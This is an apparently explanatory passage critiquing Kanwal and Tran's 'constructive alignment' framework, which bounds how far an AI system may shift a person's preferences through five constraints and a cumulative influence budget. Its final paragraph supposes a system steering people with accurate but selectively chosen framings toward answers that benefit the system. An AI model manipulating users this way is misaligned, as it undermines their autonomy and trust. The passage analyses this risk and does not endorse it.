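Kanwal and Tran accept that systems will influence people and try to set limits on how. Under their proposal, which they call constructive alignment, a system should improve a person's well-being only in ways that meet five constraints:

- It doesn't create too much conflict between the person's immediate wants, goals, commitments and values.
- The person, looking back at the end of the period, largely endorses what happened.
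- The person's preferences don't move too far or too fast.
- Factual errors in the beliefs behind those preferences don't grow.
- When the system is unsure what the person wants, it keeps their future options open.

The limit on influence compares the person's expected preferences with those they would have under some baseline. If Δ(t) is the distance between the two at time t, the system must satisfy

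$$\sum_t \Delta(t)\le B \quad\text{and}\quad \Delta(t)\le\delta \text{ at every } t$$

Suppose Bob's interest in conspiracy videos would stay at 2 on a ten-point scale without the app, and the app raises it to 3. With a weekly check and a total budget B of 6, the app would reach its limit after six weeks.

The budget would treat a growing interest in the piano the same way. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing an educational system with a human tutor instead of with no system, and admit that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable for someone with an addiction. The baseline therefore decides much of what counts as excessive influence, but the framework doesn't specify which one to use. It also doesn't specify how to measure preferences that nobody can observe directly, or how large the limits should be. The proposal includes no experiments, so nobody has shown that a working system could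 meet all five constraints.

The constraint on factual errors is the most promising way to separate good reasons from manipulation, because someone can check facts without deciding what a person ought to want. But a system that meets the constraint could still steer people with true statements. Both descriptions in the lung cancer experiment were accurate, and the system could pick whichever one leads people to the answer that benefits it.
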